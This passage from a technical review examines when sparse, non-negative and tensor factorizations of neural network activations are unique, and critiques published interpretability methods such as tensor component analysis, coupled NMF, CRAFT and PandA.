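In simulations where a fifth of the entries in each true factor were non-zero, truncation reduced the average error of the factors by between 38% and 79% compared with a method that does not look for zeros. Its error was also lower than that of an L1 method by Allen (2012), but it was worse at excluding irrelevant entries. In arrays of 1,000 × 10 × 10 with two components, it gave a non-zero value to 8.6% of the entries that should have been zero, compared with 1.6% for the L1 method. Someone who uses the non-zero entries to identify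 the units in a component may therefore prefer the L1 method, even though its factors are less accurate. Every method was given the true number of components.

Sun and colleagues also tried their method on advertising data, an array of 5 age groups, 2 device types and 100 advertisements. A single component with 10 advertisements predicted the next day's click rates with an error of 0.511, compared with 0.534 for linear regression. This result doesn't show that the decomposition is unique, because a useful predictor can be one of several equally good decompositions.

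### When zeros prove uniqueness

Sparsity can make the factors of a matrix unique when the product form alone cannot. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, study the factorization X = AB, where each stimulus evokes at most k of the R components. They allow negative entries but require the unit factors to be linearly independent, so there cannot be more components than units.

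With three components and k = 2, factorization becomes a problem in plane geometry. After scaling, each stimulus is a point in a plane and the three unit factors are the corners of a triangle. A stimulus that lacks one component lies on the line through the other two corners. Finding a factorization therefore means finding three lines that together pass through all the points.

Suppose four different stimuli lie on one line. A factorization that does not use this line has three other lines, and each crosses it at most once. Together they cover at most three of the four points, so every valid factorization must include the line. That leaves two lines to determine. Three points on one of them fix it by the same argument, and two further points fix the last. Nine stimuli split 4, 3 and 2 among the lines therefore determine the components.

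Nine stimuli divided 3, 3 and 3 among the lines may not determine a unique triangle. Cohen and Gillis give an arrangement that fits two different triangles, which refutes an earlier published theorem that required only three stimuli per line. Random points have probability zero of forming this arrangement.

In general, the factorization is unique if, for every component, at least

⌊R(R − 2)/(R − k)⌋ + 1

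stimuli lack it, and any R − 1 of these stimuli evoke linearly independent responses. The brackets mean rounding down. With ten components, of which each stimulus may evoke nine, every component must be absent from 81 stimuli, and the whole experiment needs at least 810. If each stimulus evokes at most five, the requirement falls to 17 stimuli per component. Each stimulus then counts towards five components, so 34 in total can be enough. An older condition would have required about 1,500.

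The theorem assumes an exact factorization and rules out only other factorizations that obey the same limit k. Under these restrictions, one can use the positions of the zeros to prove that the factorization is unique. *BLISS* (2026) describes later work that replaces the counting with geometric conditions on the sparse factors and selects the factorization by minimizing a volume, much as minimum-volume NMF does.

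Cohen and Gillis note that most papers with an L1 penalty do not discuss identifiability. In those papers, the penalty only selects one of the possible answers. In the two-unit example from the start, the factorization with one component per unit has six non-zeros, as does the one with one component per stimulus, while the sum and difference have eight. Minimizing the number of non-zeros therefore excludes the sum and difference, as the sign constraint did, and leaves the other two tied. An analyst can break the tie by counting only the non-zeros in the unit factors. Every run will then favour one component per unit, but that agreement comes from the counting rule, as it does with rotation to simple structure.

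### More components than units

Many proposed decompositions of language models, including those from sparse autoencoders, have more components than the layer has units. Such models are called overcomplete, and Cohen and Gillis's theorem does not cover them. In *When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?*, Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2013) prove uniqueness for an overcomplete model of text. Each document mixes several topics, each topic has its own words, each with a probability, and there are more topics than words in the vocabulary. The data are tables of how often groups of words occur together.

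These tables do not determine the topics if every word of a document comes from a freshly drawn topic. Anandkumar and colleagues therefore assume persistence, meaning that n successive words share a topic. When n = 2, each topic is reflected in pairs of words, and there are many more pairs than words. Four words form six pairs of different words, so six topics with two words each can each have a different pair. The theorem requires such a matching, in which each topic has its own group of n words, and a lower bound on the Kruskal rank of the topic-word table.

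The proof shows that the sparsest vectors a single topic could have produced are the topics themselves. A mixture of a few topics fails because its table of word pairs does not have the product form. A mixture of many topics has too few zeros, because the topics use sufficiently different words that their mixture spreads over too many pairs.

If the words of each topic are chosen at random, the number of topics can grow in proportion to pⁿ for a vocabulary of p words. Each topic must then have at least about log p words and at most about p^(1/n). For 10,000 words and n = 2, that means 10 to 100 words per topic, up to constant factors. A larger n allows more topics but requires each to be sparser.

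This result applies to a special kind of Tucker decomposition that is more general than CP. It relies on two assumptions about how the text arose: persistence, which produces zeros in the core, and a limited vocabulary for each topic, which produces zeros in the factors. Applying the theorem to a network would require evidence that the network's features persist in a comparable way, which a penalty in the fitting program cannot provide.

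### A unit that responds only to two inputs together

A very small network can defeat both non-negativity and sparsity. It has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. The output of unit 1 is a and the output of unit 2 is b. The activations form an array of unit by a by b. If each input factor lists the value at 0 and then the value at 1, the array is

(1, 0) ⊗ (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) + (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1)

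Every Kruskal rank is 2, so the ranks sum to 6, the minimum that Kruskal's condition requires for two components. This decomposition is therefore unique even without a sign constraint, and its components are "a" and "b".

Now add a third unit with the output ReLU(a + b − 1). It gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. No unit's responses are a weighted sum of the other two units' responses, so the rank rises to three. At least two non-negative decompositions with three components fit exactly:

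| Fit | Component | Unit factor | Factor over a | Factor over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By unit | a | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| By unit | b | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| By unit | a and b | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| By input | a without b | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| By input | b without a | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| By input | both | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The fit by unit describes what each unit detects. The fit by input has one component for each combination of inputs that produces a response, and its last component covers all three units.

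These two are the extremes of a continuous family. In the fit by unit, "a" and "a and b" have the same factor over a, and "a" covers both values of b while "a and b" covers only one. This is the nested pattern for which Wang and Yuan showed that part of the larger component can move to the smaller one. For any s and t between 0 and 1, the following components also fit exactly:

- (1, 0, 0) ⊗ (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 1 − s)
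- (0, 1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1 − t) ⊗ (0, 1)
- (s, t, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1)

Setting s = t = 0 gives the fit by unit, and s = t = 1 gives the fit by input.

There are no other non-negative fits with three components. Unit 3 responds only when both inputs are 1, and non-negative components can't cancel each other, so one component must be zero for every other input combination. A second must cover unit 1's response to a alone, and a third must cover unit 2's response to b alone. A single component could not cover both, because it would also be positive when both inputs are 0, where no unit responds. The fits can differ only in how they divide the responses of units 1 and 2 among the components when both inputs are 1. The sign constraint therefore fixes the number of components and their rough roles, but not their exact values.

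Sparsity narrows the choice of fit but does not settle it. The fit by unit has 11 non-zeros, with 3 in its unit factors and 4 in each of the two sets of input factors. The fit by input also has 11, split 5, 3 and 3. When s or t lies strictly between 0 and 1 there are 12 or 13, so the total count favours the extremes but does not distinguish between them. Sun and colleagues select the number of components and the sparsity with a criterion that weighs the error against this same count, so their criterion also gives a tie.

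Other measures of sparsity do choose, but they disagree:

| Measure to be minimized | Fit by unit | Fit by input |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zeros in all modes | 11 | 11 |
| Non-zeros in the unit mode | 3 | 5 |
| Non-zeros in the two input modes | 8 | 6 |
| L1 norm of unit factors, each input factor scaled to sum to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| L1 norm of unit factors, each input factor scaled to length 1 | 3.83 | 5 |
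| L1 norm of all factors, at the cheapest scaling | 10.56 | 10.33 |

A penalty on the number of non-zeros selects the fit by unit when applied to the unit mode, and the fit by input when applied to the input modes. With an L1 penalty on the unit mode, the result also depends on how the other factors are scaled. If each input factor sums to 1, the unit factors of any exact non-negative fit sum to 5, the total of the array, so the penalty is the same for all such fits. If each input factor has Euclidean length 1, the same penalty selects the fit by unit.

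An L1 penalty on all three modes selects the fit by input. The penalty adds up the cube roots of the components' totals, by the formula above. These totals are 2, 2 and 1 in the fit by unit and 1, 1 and 3 in the fit by input. The totals in the fit by input are more unequal, and the sum of their cube roots is smaller.

### What carries over to a real layer

Unit 3 is an ordinary ReLU unit with two equal weights and a negative bias. The example does not show how often trained layers contain such units or how much of a layer's activity they account for.

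It does not depend on having as many components as units. If we replace each unit with 100 units that respond in the same way at different strengths, the array has 300 units but still needs only three components. The units' responses to the pair of inputs can move between components exactly as before.

Recording the network again after a suitable change can make the decomposition unique. Suppose the constant in unit 3 is −1 in one recording and −1.5 in another. Its response to the pair falls from 1 to 0.5, while units 1 and 2 respond as before. With the recording as a fourth mode, "a and b" has the factor (1, 0.5) and the other two components have (1, 1). Every subset of components now satisfies the Lovitz-Petrov condition, so the fit by unit is the only decomposition into three components, even if negative entries are allowed. The fit by input fails because its "both" component would have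 to weaken in all three units at once. But a change that halved all three units' responses to the pair would make the fit by input unique instead. The components recovered therefore depend on what the experimenter varies.

Suppressing a component inside the network may not distinguish the two fits. If the next layer uses only unit 3, removing "a and b" has exactly the same effect on the output as removing "both". The test would show that either component matters, but not which is the better description. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need an output that also depends on unit 1 or unit 2, and a prediction about that output made before the test.

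The example also depends on inputs with only two values. With three evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, unit 3 alone has a response table with rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 1), which has rank 2. With n values the rank is n − 1, so a single thresholded unit needs ten components if each input varies in steps of 0.1. None of the ten is a separate cause, and halving the step size would double their number.

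## The first factorizations of trained networks, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 two research teams published factorizations of the activity of artificial networks. Alex Williams, Surya Ganguli and colleagues wanted a method for analyzing brain recordings and used artificial networks to check it. Uday Singh Saini and Evangelos Papalexakis wanted to explain the networks themselves, and they had no known answer to compare their factors with.

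### Tensor component analysis on simulated networks

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales*, Williams, Kim and colleagues (2018) use the name tensor component analysis (TCA) for a CP decomposition of a neuron-by-time-by-trial array. Neural activity changes within milliseconds during a trial and over many days as an animal learns. Each TCA component has one factor for the fast changes and another for the slow ones.

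Their first test was a simulated linear network. Two input signals drive a population of neurons, and the strength of each signal varies from trial to trial. Let w_ir be the weight from signal r to neuron i, b_jr the value of the signal at time j, and g_kr its strength on trial k. The activity is then

x_ijk = w_i1 · b_j1 · g_k1 + w_i2 · b_j2 · g_k2 + noise

Apart from the noise, this is a CP model with two components. Williams and colleagues had chosen the weights, signals and strengths, so they could compare every fitted factor with the true one. A two-component fit closely matched all the true factors.

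PCA and independent component analysis (ICA) did not recover these numbers from the unfolded array. PCA requires orthogonal factors, and ICA, also a matrix method, chooses factors that are as statistically independent as possible. Nothing in the network made its weights, signals or strengths orthogonal or independent.

This network was built with a multilinear law, a known number of causes and true values for reference, so it met the first, third and fourth conditions from chemistry. The test shows that the method works when the law holds, but not that the law holds in a trained network or a brain.

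The second test used a recurrent network, in which units feed their outputs back to one another at every time step. Williams and colleagues trained it to report whether a noisy input was positive or negative on average, and recorded its activity throughout training. A single CP component captured the main pattern in that activity, although nobody had built a CP model into the network. The signs of the entries in the component's neuron factor separated units that responded more strongly to positive inputs from those that responded more strongly to negative ones. The trial factor had opposite signs on the two kinds of trial and grew in magnitude as the network learned.

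Williams and colleagues then sorted the rows and columns of the network's weight matrix by the neuron factor. The sorted matrix showed two competing groups, in which units with the same preference excited each other and inhibited the rest. This is good evidence that the sorting means something, because the fit used only activity, not weights. Researchers can read every connection in an artificial network, which is rarely possible in a brain. But the weights confirm only the two groups, whereas the first simulation supplied a true value for each entry of the factor.

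The recurrent network is also not a test of CP's uniqueness. A single component has no rotation ambiguity, because the invertible matrix Q is then a single number that changes only the scale. If the activity were exactly one component, PCA without centring would give the same neuron factor from the unfolded array. The sorting worked because training had produced activity with one dominant pattern.

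Nor does the number of components necessarily count mechanisms. Suppose one component describes the input to each unit, its time factor is never negative, and the units then apply a ReLU. The output is

max(0, w_i · b_j · g_k) = w_i⁺ · b_j · g_k⁺ + w_i⁻ · b_j · g_k⁻

Here x⁺ is max(x, 0) and x⁻ is max(−x, 0). The ReLU has split one mechanism's signed component into two non-negative components, one for each group of units. They have the same time course, so an unconstrained CP fit cannot separate them. If the factors must be non-negative, the decomposition is unique by Wang and Yuan's criterion, because the two components share no units or trials.

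### Pixels and layers with one input factor

Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, factorize a network's inputs and several of its layers together. They show the trained network a set of test images and arrange the results in tables with one column per image. The table D_i holds the pixels of colour channel i, and A_j holds the activations of layer j. The method looks for non-negative matrices P_i, O_j and F that minimize

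J = Σ_i ‖D_i − P_i Fᵀ‖² + Σ_j ‖A_j − O_j Fᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each column of F is an input factor, which gives the strength of one component in every image. All the tables share F, but each has its own factors for its pixels or units. A component therefore links a group of images to a pattern of pixels and to a group of units in each layer.

The fit uses update rules from Lee and Seung. For the pixel factors, the rule is

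P_i ← P_i ∗ (D_i F) / (P_i Fᵀ F)

with multiplication and division entry by entry. An entry grows when the current fit is too small for the images in its component and shrinks when it is too large. Since the program only multiplies by non-negative ratios, no entry can become negative.

This model avoids the mistake of treating unit 17 of one layer as the same unit in the next, because every layer has its own unit factors. But it also loses the uniqueness of a tensor decomposition. To see this, stack all the tables on top of one another, so that X has a row for every pixel and every unit in every layer, and stack the matrices P_i and O_j in the same order to form W. The squared errors of separate blocks of rows simply add up, so

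J = ‖X − W Fᵀ‖²

W and F are non-negative exactly when all the original factor matrices are, so coupled factorization is a single NMF of a tall matrix. Adding a layer gives this matrix more rows but still leaves it with two modes, and Kruskal's condition can never hold for two modes.

The two-unit example shows what this means in practice. Its two slices had only one CP decomposition with two components. If they are two layers in the coupled model, the stacked matrix has at least two exact non-negative factorizations:

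| Source of the row | Responses to the two stimuli | Weights with input factors (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Weights with input factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Layer 2, unit 1 | (4, 2) | (2, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

CP ruled out the last column because a component had to keep the same unit factor in both slices. The coupled model allows a different unit factor in each layer. The factorization can still be unique if its factors have zeros in the right places, as with any NMF, but neither the coupling nor the number of layers guarantees this.

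Saini and Papalexakis called the model a proof of concept and described tensor modelling as an active direction. In *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, another workshop paper from 2018, they specified PARAFAC2 and reported that preliminary results agreed with those of the matrix model. Their 2020 and 2022 versions still use coupled matrices, and both list other architectures, but not tensors, as future work.

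### Fitting error and training quality

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Saini and Papalexakis trained a small network with two convolutional layers on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images for one pass. Test accuracy was 83%, 89%, 93% and 95%, respectively. They fitted the coupled model to each network with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 components. For every number of components, networks trained on less data had lower root-mean-square error. Saini and Papalexakis concluded that a poorly trained network maps images into a space with fewer dimensions, and that one could detect this without labels.

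In a second experiment they withheld whole classes. Accuracy was 9% for a network trained only on the digit 0, 50% for one trained on 0 to 4, 47% for one trained on 5 to 9, and 93% for one trained on all ten digits. Again, the networks with less complete training had lower errors.

Neither of the 2018 papers describes any correction for the size of the activations, and without one these errors cannot establish a difference in rank. Suppose we halve the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and double the weights that the next layer applies to its output. The network's outputs stay the same, but the ReLU layer's activations are half as large. If we keep the same input factors and halve the values in the unit factors, the root-mean-square error for that layer also halves, even though the rank has not changed.

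Activation size could differ between these networks. If the batches were of equal size, one pass through a quarter of the images updates the weights a quarter as many times, so they have less time to grow. A fairer measure would divide each layer's squared error by the sum of its squared activations. Size also affects the factors, because the data with the largest variance can dominate a coupled factorization. Tan and Meyer, who warn of this, recommend trying several scalings and reporting each dataset's error separately.

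Saini and Papalexakis also offer the singular values of each layer as evidence. These suit the question better, because they fall quickly when a layer uses few dimensions. On the plots' logarithmic axis, scaling the activations moves the whole curve up or down, while changing the number of dimensions used alters its shape. Saini and Papalexakis report a clear difference between the curves for the deeper layer but do not separate these two effects.

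Saini and Papalexakis's explanation for a link with rank is also doubtful. They expect the rank to reflect the complexity of what the network has learned, and they say that one component is enough for a linear relationship. But a layer that copies its input is linear and needs as many components as the images do. Good training could also lower the rank, because a perfect digit classifier could turn all images of the same digit into one pattern in its last hidden layer, which would then need at most ten components.

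The same paper reports consistent results on the image networks AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. It also reports that the factorization error followed the same trend as the test loss while a VGG network was training. Test loss usually falls as a network improves, but on MNIST the better networks had higher factorization errors. If both findings hold, the relationship between error and performance changes direction between settings, which could happen if activation size were driving it. Saini and Papalexakis suggest using the error to decide when to stop training, but that would require knowing in advance whether the error rises or falls as the network improves.

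### Concepts in a photograph classifier

In *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saini and Papalexakis (2020) moved from digits to CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 superclasses such as trees and flowers. They analysed three of the 18 layers of ResNet-18. Their new model adds penalties on the size of the factors or, in some experiments, fixes the length of each pixel and unit factor at 1.

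The fixed lengths do not solve the scaling problem. All tables share the input factors, so a component whose pixel and unit factors have length 1 must have the same overall size in every colour channel and every layer. If one layer has much larger activations than another, the model cannot fit both well unless the analyst rescales the data first.

Saini and Papalexakis fitted 20 components. For each one they added up the input factor over the images of every class, listed the classes with the highest totals and named the component after the leading superclass. The network had not seen the superclass labels in training. Many components were easy to recognize, but others were mixed:

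| Leading classes | Name given to the component |
|---|---|
| tulip, rose, poppy | flowers |
| willow, maple, pine, oak | trees |
| oak, willow, maple, pine | trees |
| motorcycle, bicycle, tiger | vehicles |
| telephone, cockroach, cup | household electrical devices |
| caterpillar, skunk, worm | reptiles |

The naming rule gives every component a name, even a very mixed one. None of the leading classes in the last row is a reptile. There are as many components as superclasses, but two components correspond to trees, so the components do not match the superclasses used to judge them one to one. The third condition therefore fails even if we accept superclasses as the real things to be counted.

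The next version is Saini and Papalexakis's 2022 paper, *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its table lists only ten of the 20 components, and the stated reason for omitting the others is brevity. The omitted components include the second tree component and the three mixed ones above, so the published clusters look more coherent than the full set.

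Even the coherent clusters may have little to do with training. Photographs of forests have similar colours, and the model includes the pixels. Factorizing the activations of an untrained ResNet-18 on the same photographs would show how much of the grouping comes from the images, but neither version reports this comparison. The pixel factors also reflect how the photographs were framed. In one of the tree components, the strongest pixels were in the right half of the frame, although trees are not generally more common on that side. The same problem arises whenever a factorization treats position in ordinary photographs as a mode.

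Saini and Papalexakis also measured the cosine similarity between the unit factors of different components within each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for proportional factors and 0 for factors with no units in common. It fell in the deeper layers, so the groups of units became more distinct. Training may have caused this by separating the categories, but sparser activations in deep layers would also reduce the overlap.

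This result counts against the planned PARAFAC2 model. Applied to layers instead of chromatography runs, its constant-overlap rule would require the cosine similarity between any two unit factors to be the same at every layer. If the fall in similarity is real, this network violates the assumption that could make the factors unique.

The 2022 version tests stability by varying the penalty on the input factors from 0.001 to 1. Saini and Papalexakis computed how similar each pair of images was according to the input factors, then compared these similarities across penalties. The scores were 0.95 or 0.96, where 1 means perfect agreement. But this comparison cannot detect a rotation. If F now has a column for each image, as in the later papers, and Q is any rotation, then

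(QF)ᵀ(QF) = FᵀQᵀQF = FᵀF

For example, two images with component weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) could instead have the weights (3.16, 0) and (1.90, 2.53). The first image changes from a mixture to a single component, but the similarities between the images stay the same. The high scores therefore show that the fits agree on which photographs are alike, but not that they agree on the components.

Saini and Papalexakis also compared their pixel patterns by eye with the output of LIME and Grad-CAM, two methods that highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's decision. The patterns often covered the object but sometimes the background. The comparison did not include the units.

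The most direct test of a link with the network's decisions used TCAV, a method by Been Kim and colleagues. It works in three steps:

1. Collect example images of a concept and some other images, and record a layer's activations for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept.
3. For images of a chosen class, count how often a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for that class.

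Saini and Papalexakis applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and got their concepts by factorizing the network's responses to CIFAR-100. For this experiment they replaced the earlier penalties with one that encourages different groups of images to use different components. A component whose top CIFAR-100 classes were dolphins, whales and plains scored highest for ships, aeroplanes and birds, and they attributed this to blue backgrounds. Another, whose top classes were pickup trucks, lawn mowers and telephones, scored highest for cars and trucks. With a different penalty, a component of trains, bridges and castles was associated with trucks, aeroplanes and ships, which they noted are all vehicles.

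These explanations came after the scores, and one is based on background colour while another is based on the kind of object. A prediction made beforehand, such as that blue images of any object would raise the score for ships, could have failed. The scores come from the network rather than from the fit, so they can partly substitute for the reference measurements used in chemistry. But TCAV takes only example images from the factorization and computes its own direction across the units, so the scores would not change if the unit factors were wrong and the example images stayed the same.

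## Parts and appearances in image networks, 2018 to 2023

Researchers can use a component's channel factor to predict where in a photograph the component should appear and what should change when it is strengthened or removed. Several groups working on image networks tested one or both predictions. Most used NMF on a matrix, which has no third mode. PandA, a method from 2022, kept the third mode and required only one of its two factor matrices to be non-negative.

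### Channel groups in one photograph

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Chris Olah and colleagues wanted to show what a layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet detects in a given photograph. A layer has hundreds of channels, too many to display, so they flattened its activations for that photograph into a matrix of position by channel and factorized it with NMF. Each component consists of a map over the photograph and a group of channels that are active together where the map is strong.

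Olah and colleagues computed new groups for each photograph and thought that groups from one photograph would not work well on another. A group therefore summarizes the network's response to one photograph and need not be a lasting part of the network. They also suggested factorizing other quantities, such as the gradient, to show what would change the network's output. Their evidence for the non-negativity constraint was their own experience that the groups seemed "more independent and semantically meaningful" with it than without it.

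### Heat maps and labelled parts

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, factorized many photographs together. They stacked the position-by-channel matrices of n images, each with h × w positions, into one matrix A with n · h · w rows and one column per channel. They then looked for non-negative matrices H and W with

A ≈ HW

Each row of W is a pattern over channels, and the matching column of H gives that pattern's strength at every position of every image. Reshaping that column produces one heat map per image.

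Every position in every image has its own row, so a beak can belong to the same component wherever it appears. But images and positions share a mode, so the model is a matrix factorization, which can be unique only if its factors have zeros in the right places.

To test the maps, Collins and colleagues took five sets of 5 to 41 photographs from the iCoseg collection and outlined the parts of the main objects by hand. They used activations from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet. In a set showing a gymnast, a single component covered most of her body. With two components, her midsection was separated from her limbs, and with three, her arms were separated from her legs. A fourth component covered the beam. The number of components therefore sets the level of detail rather than matching a fixed number of parts.

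Collins and colleagues measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that a map and a labelled region share divided by the area that either covers. With three components, IoU was 55% for the pyramids in one set, 33% for the gymnast's legs and 21% for the elephants' legs. The scoring partly explains the low values for small parts. The researchers turned each component's heat maps into outlines by keeping the top quarter of the values, so a part that fills 5% of the pictures can reach an IoU of at most about 20%, even if the outline contains all of it.

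The scoring also helped the components, because the program gave each one the label of every part more than half covered by its outline, then measured the IoU with those parts combined. One component was therefore labelled "torso/back/head". A stricter test used cows and horses from another collection, PASCAL-Parts. Collins and colleagues named the three components after looking at five of about 140 images, then measured the agreement over the whole set. After they sharpened the maps, the IoU for cows' heads was 45%, compared with 42% for a model trained on labelled parts. For horses' heads it was 31%, compared with 47%.

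On the same images, the method matched the labelled parts clearly better when applied to later blocks of layers than to earlier ones. This suggests that the maps depend on what the network has computed and not just on colours in the photographs.

Tests with a single component provide no evidence about the effect of the non-negativity constraint, because the best one-component approximation of a non-negative matrix can always be chosen non-negative. In one such test, on 20 classes of photographs from PASCAL VOC, the component located the common object in 43.5% of cases on average, slightly more than the 42.0% for the best earlier method. An ordinary singular value decomposition without centring would have found the same component.

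Ruihan Zhang and colleagues later compared k-means, PCA and NMF on classifiers with ReLU units and found that NMF gave the most interpretable concepts, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022).

### CRAFT and its human studies

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, asked whether such components help people predict what a network will do. They use "concept" for a component. Their method has four main steps:

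1. Collect the images that the network assigns to one class, whether or not it is right, and cut random crops from them.
2. Average each channel over all positions in the crop, which gives a matrix of crop by channel, and factorize this matrix as UWᵀ with NMF. U gives the strength of each concept in each crop, and the columns of W are its channel factors.
3. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorize their activations at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts.
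4. Multiply the strengths in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and let the rest of the network compute its output.

The last step measures importance. If M_i is the random multiplier for concept i, M₋ᵢ stands for all the other multipliers and Y is the output, the concept's total Sobol index is

S_i = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only concept i can still vary. It includes the concept's interactions with other concepts.

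In the main study, participants saw images with a network's decisions and an explanation of each decision, then predicted the network's decisions on new images. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over three sessions. ACE is an earlier method that uses k-means to cluster the activations of image segments.

| Task | No explanation | Best heat-map method | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 62% | 82% | 71% | 94% |
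| Leaves, hard for untrained people | 75% | 85% | 79% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox, with complex errors | 60% | 60% | 47% | 52% |

CRAFT helped greatly with the husky classifier, but on leaves it was only about a percentage point ahead of the best heat maps. On foxes, participants who saw its explanations did worse than those who saw none. The study does not isolate the effect of NMF, because CRAFT and ACE also differ in how they cut up the images and rank the concepts.

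In a separate study, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people tried to pick the odd one out of five crops, four of which came from the same concept. The experts were right 70% of the time and the others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. The crops that represent a concept therefore look alike to people. As with TCAV, though, the participants judged example images, not channel factors.

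The importance scores do use the channel factors, so they depend on which factorization the program returns. Suppose an image gives the two units from the earlier example the activations (3, 3), and the output is the activation of unit 1. Both of the following factorizations are non-negative and exact. With the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), the Sobol indices are 1 and 0. With the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2), the image has strength 1 in each, so the output is 2M₁ + M₂ and the indices are 0.8 and 0.2.

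Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are generally not unique and that their method comes with no guarantee. They are reassured by the low variance between runs in their faithfulness experiments. Those experiments measure how a class score changes as concepts are removed or added, and two different sets of concepts could produce similar changes. The main finding, that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV scores, also held when they replaced NMF with PCA or ICA, so it supports the ranking method but does not favour any one factorization.

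Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) tested stability directly in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched them one to one and compared their channel factors by cosine similarity. On a score where 0 is best, k-means got 0.04 to 0.08 on three classifiers, NMF 0.14 to 0.17 and PCA 0.38 to 0.43. The comparison with PCA somewhat favours NMF and k-means, because their factors are non-negative, and two non-negative vectors can never have a negative cosine similarity, even if they are unrelated. This objection does not apply to the ranking of k-means above NMF.

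NMF also left a relative error of 0.57 to 0.75. If this is the usual ratio of the residual's length to the data's length, the concepts leave out about a third to more than half of the data's sum of squares. CRAFT's importance test changes the concepts in the rebuilt activations, so it does not test the part they leave out.

### PandA's model of an image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn a list of random numbers into an image that a second network cannot tell from a photograph. The generator's middle layers produce feature maps, which are activations arranged by channel and position. Each position affects a particular patch of the final image. Generators are useful for testing factors because anyone can see how changing a component changes the image.

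Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, factorize these feature maps into spatial parts and appearances. Let Z_i be the matrix of channel by position for generated image i. The model is

Z_i ≈ A Λ_i Pᵀ

Each column of P is a part, a non-negative pattern over positions, which might cover the eyes. Each column of A is an appearance, a pattern over channels with entries of either sign, which might produce skin or sky. The small matrix Λ_i gives the strength of every appearance in every part of image i. All images share A and P, so this is a Tucker decomposition that leaves the image mode uncompressed. It is semi-non-negative because only P is constrained to be non-negative.

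The method treats height and width as a single mode of positions, as hyperspectral unmixing did with pixels. Oldfield and colleagues found that it could not capture regions such as eyes if height and width were separate modes. When they combined the two but dropped the non-negativity constraint, every part spread over the whole picture, so the constraint does produce local parts.

Treating position as a mode suits centred faces. For other pictures, an optional refinement keeps A fixed and adjusts P to each image for a few steps. Each image then has its own parts, and only the shared starting value of P links the "eyes" of one image to those of another.

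If the columns of A and P are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), the best coefficients are Λ_i = AᵀZ_iP. Oldfield and colleagues put this formula into the squared error, which leaves only A and P to find:

L = Σ_i ‖Z_i − AAᵀ Z_i PPᵀ‖², with P ≥ 0

They minimize L as follows:

1. Arrange the activations as a matrix with one row per channel, and set A to its leading left singular vectors. Fill P with random numbers between 0 and 0.01.
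2. Hold A fixed, take a small step in P that reduces L and set any negative entries of P to zero.
3. Hold P fixed and take a small step in A that reduces L.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Unlike in the earlier least-squares example, setting negative entries to zero cannot raise the error here, provided the step is small enough.

### What the PandA objective determines

L contains A only in the product AAᵀ. For any orthogonal matrix Q,

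(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

So AQ fits exactly as well as A if QᵀΛ_i replaces Λ_i. Because of this rotation ambiguity, the data determine at most the space that the appearances span, not the individual appearances.

If there are as many appearances as channels, AAᵀ is the identity matrix for every orthonormal A, so L does not depend on the choice of A. Oldfield and colleagues use this many appearances in one of their checks.

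The algorithm does not choose between rotations either. The gradient with respect to A is A multiplied on the left by a matrix that depends on A only through AAᵀ. If the algorithm starts from AQ instead of A, every later step is the same apart from the factor Q, and the parts do not change. The singular value decomposition in step 1 therefore selects the appearances. As with PCA, the answer is unique because of the method, not because of anything known about the generator. Oldfield and colleagues found that the method also works from a random start, but the first few appearances then need not correspond to common concepts and are harder to interpret.

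L contains P only in the product PPᵀ, so without a sign constraint the parts would have the same freedom. The constraint removes it if the columns are orthonormal. For two perpendicular parts p and q,

Σ_s p_s q_s = 0

No term in this sum can be negative, so every term must be zero. Each position s therefore belongs to at most one part, and the supports are disjoint. One can then read the parts off PPᵀ. For example, the parts (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the rows

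(0.36, 0.48, 0), (0.48, 0.64, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

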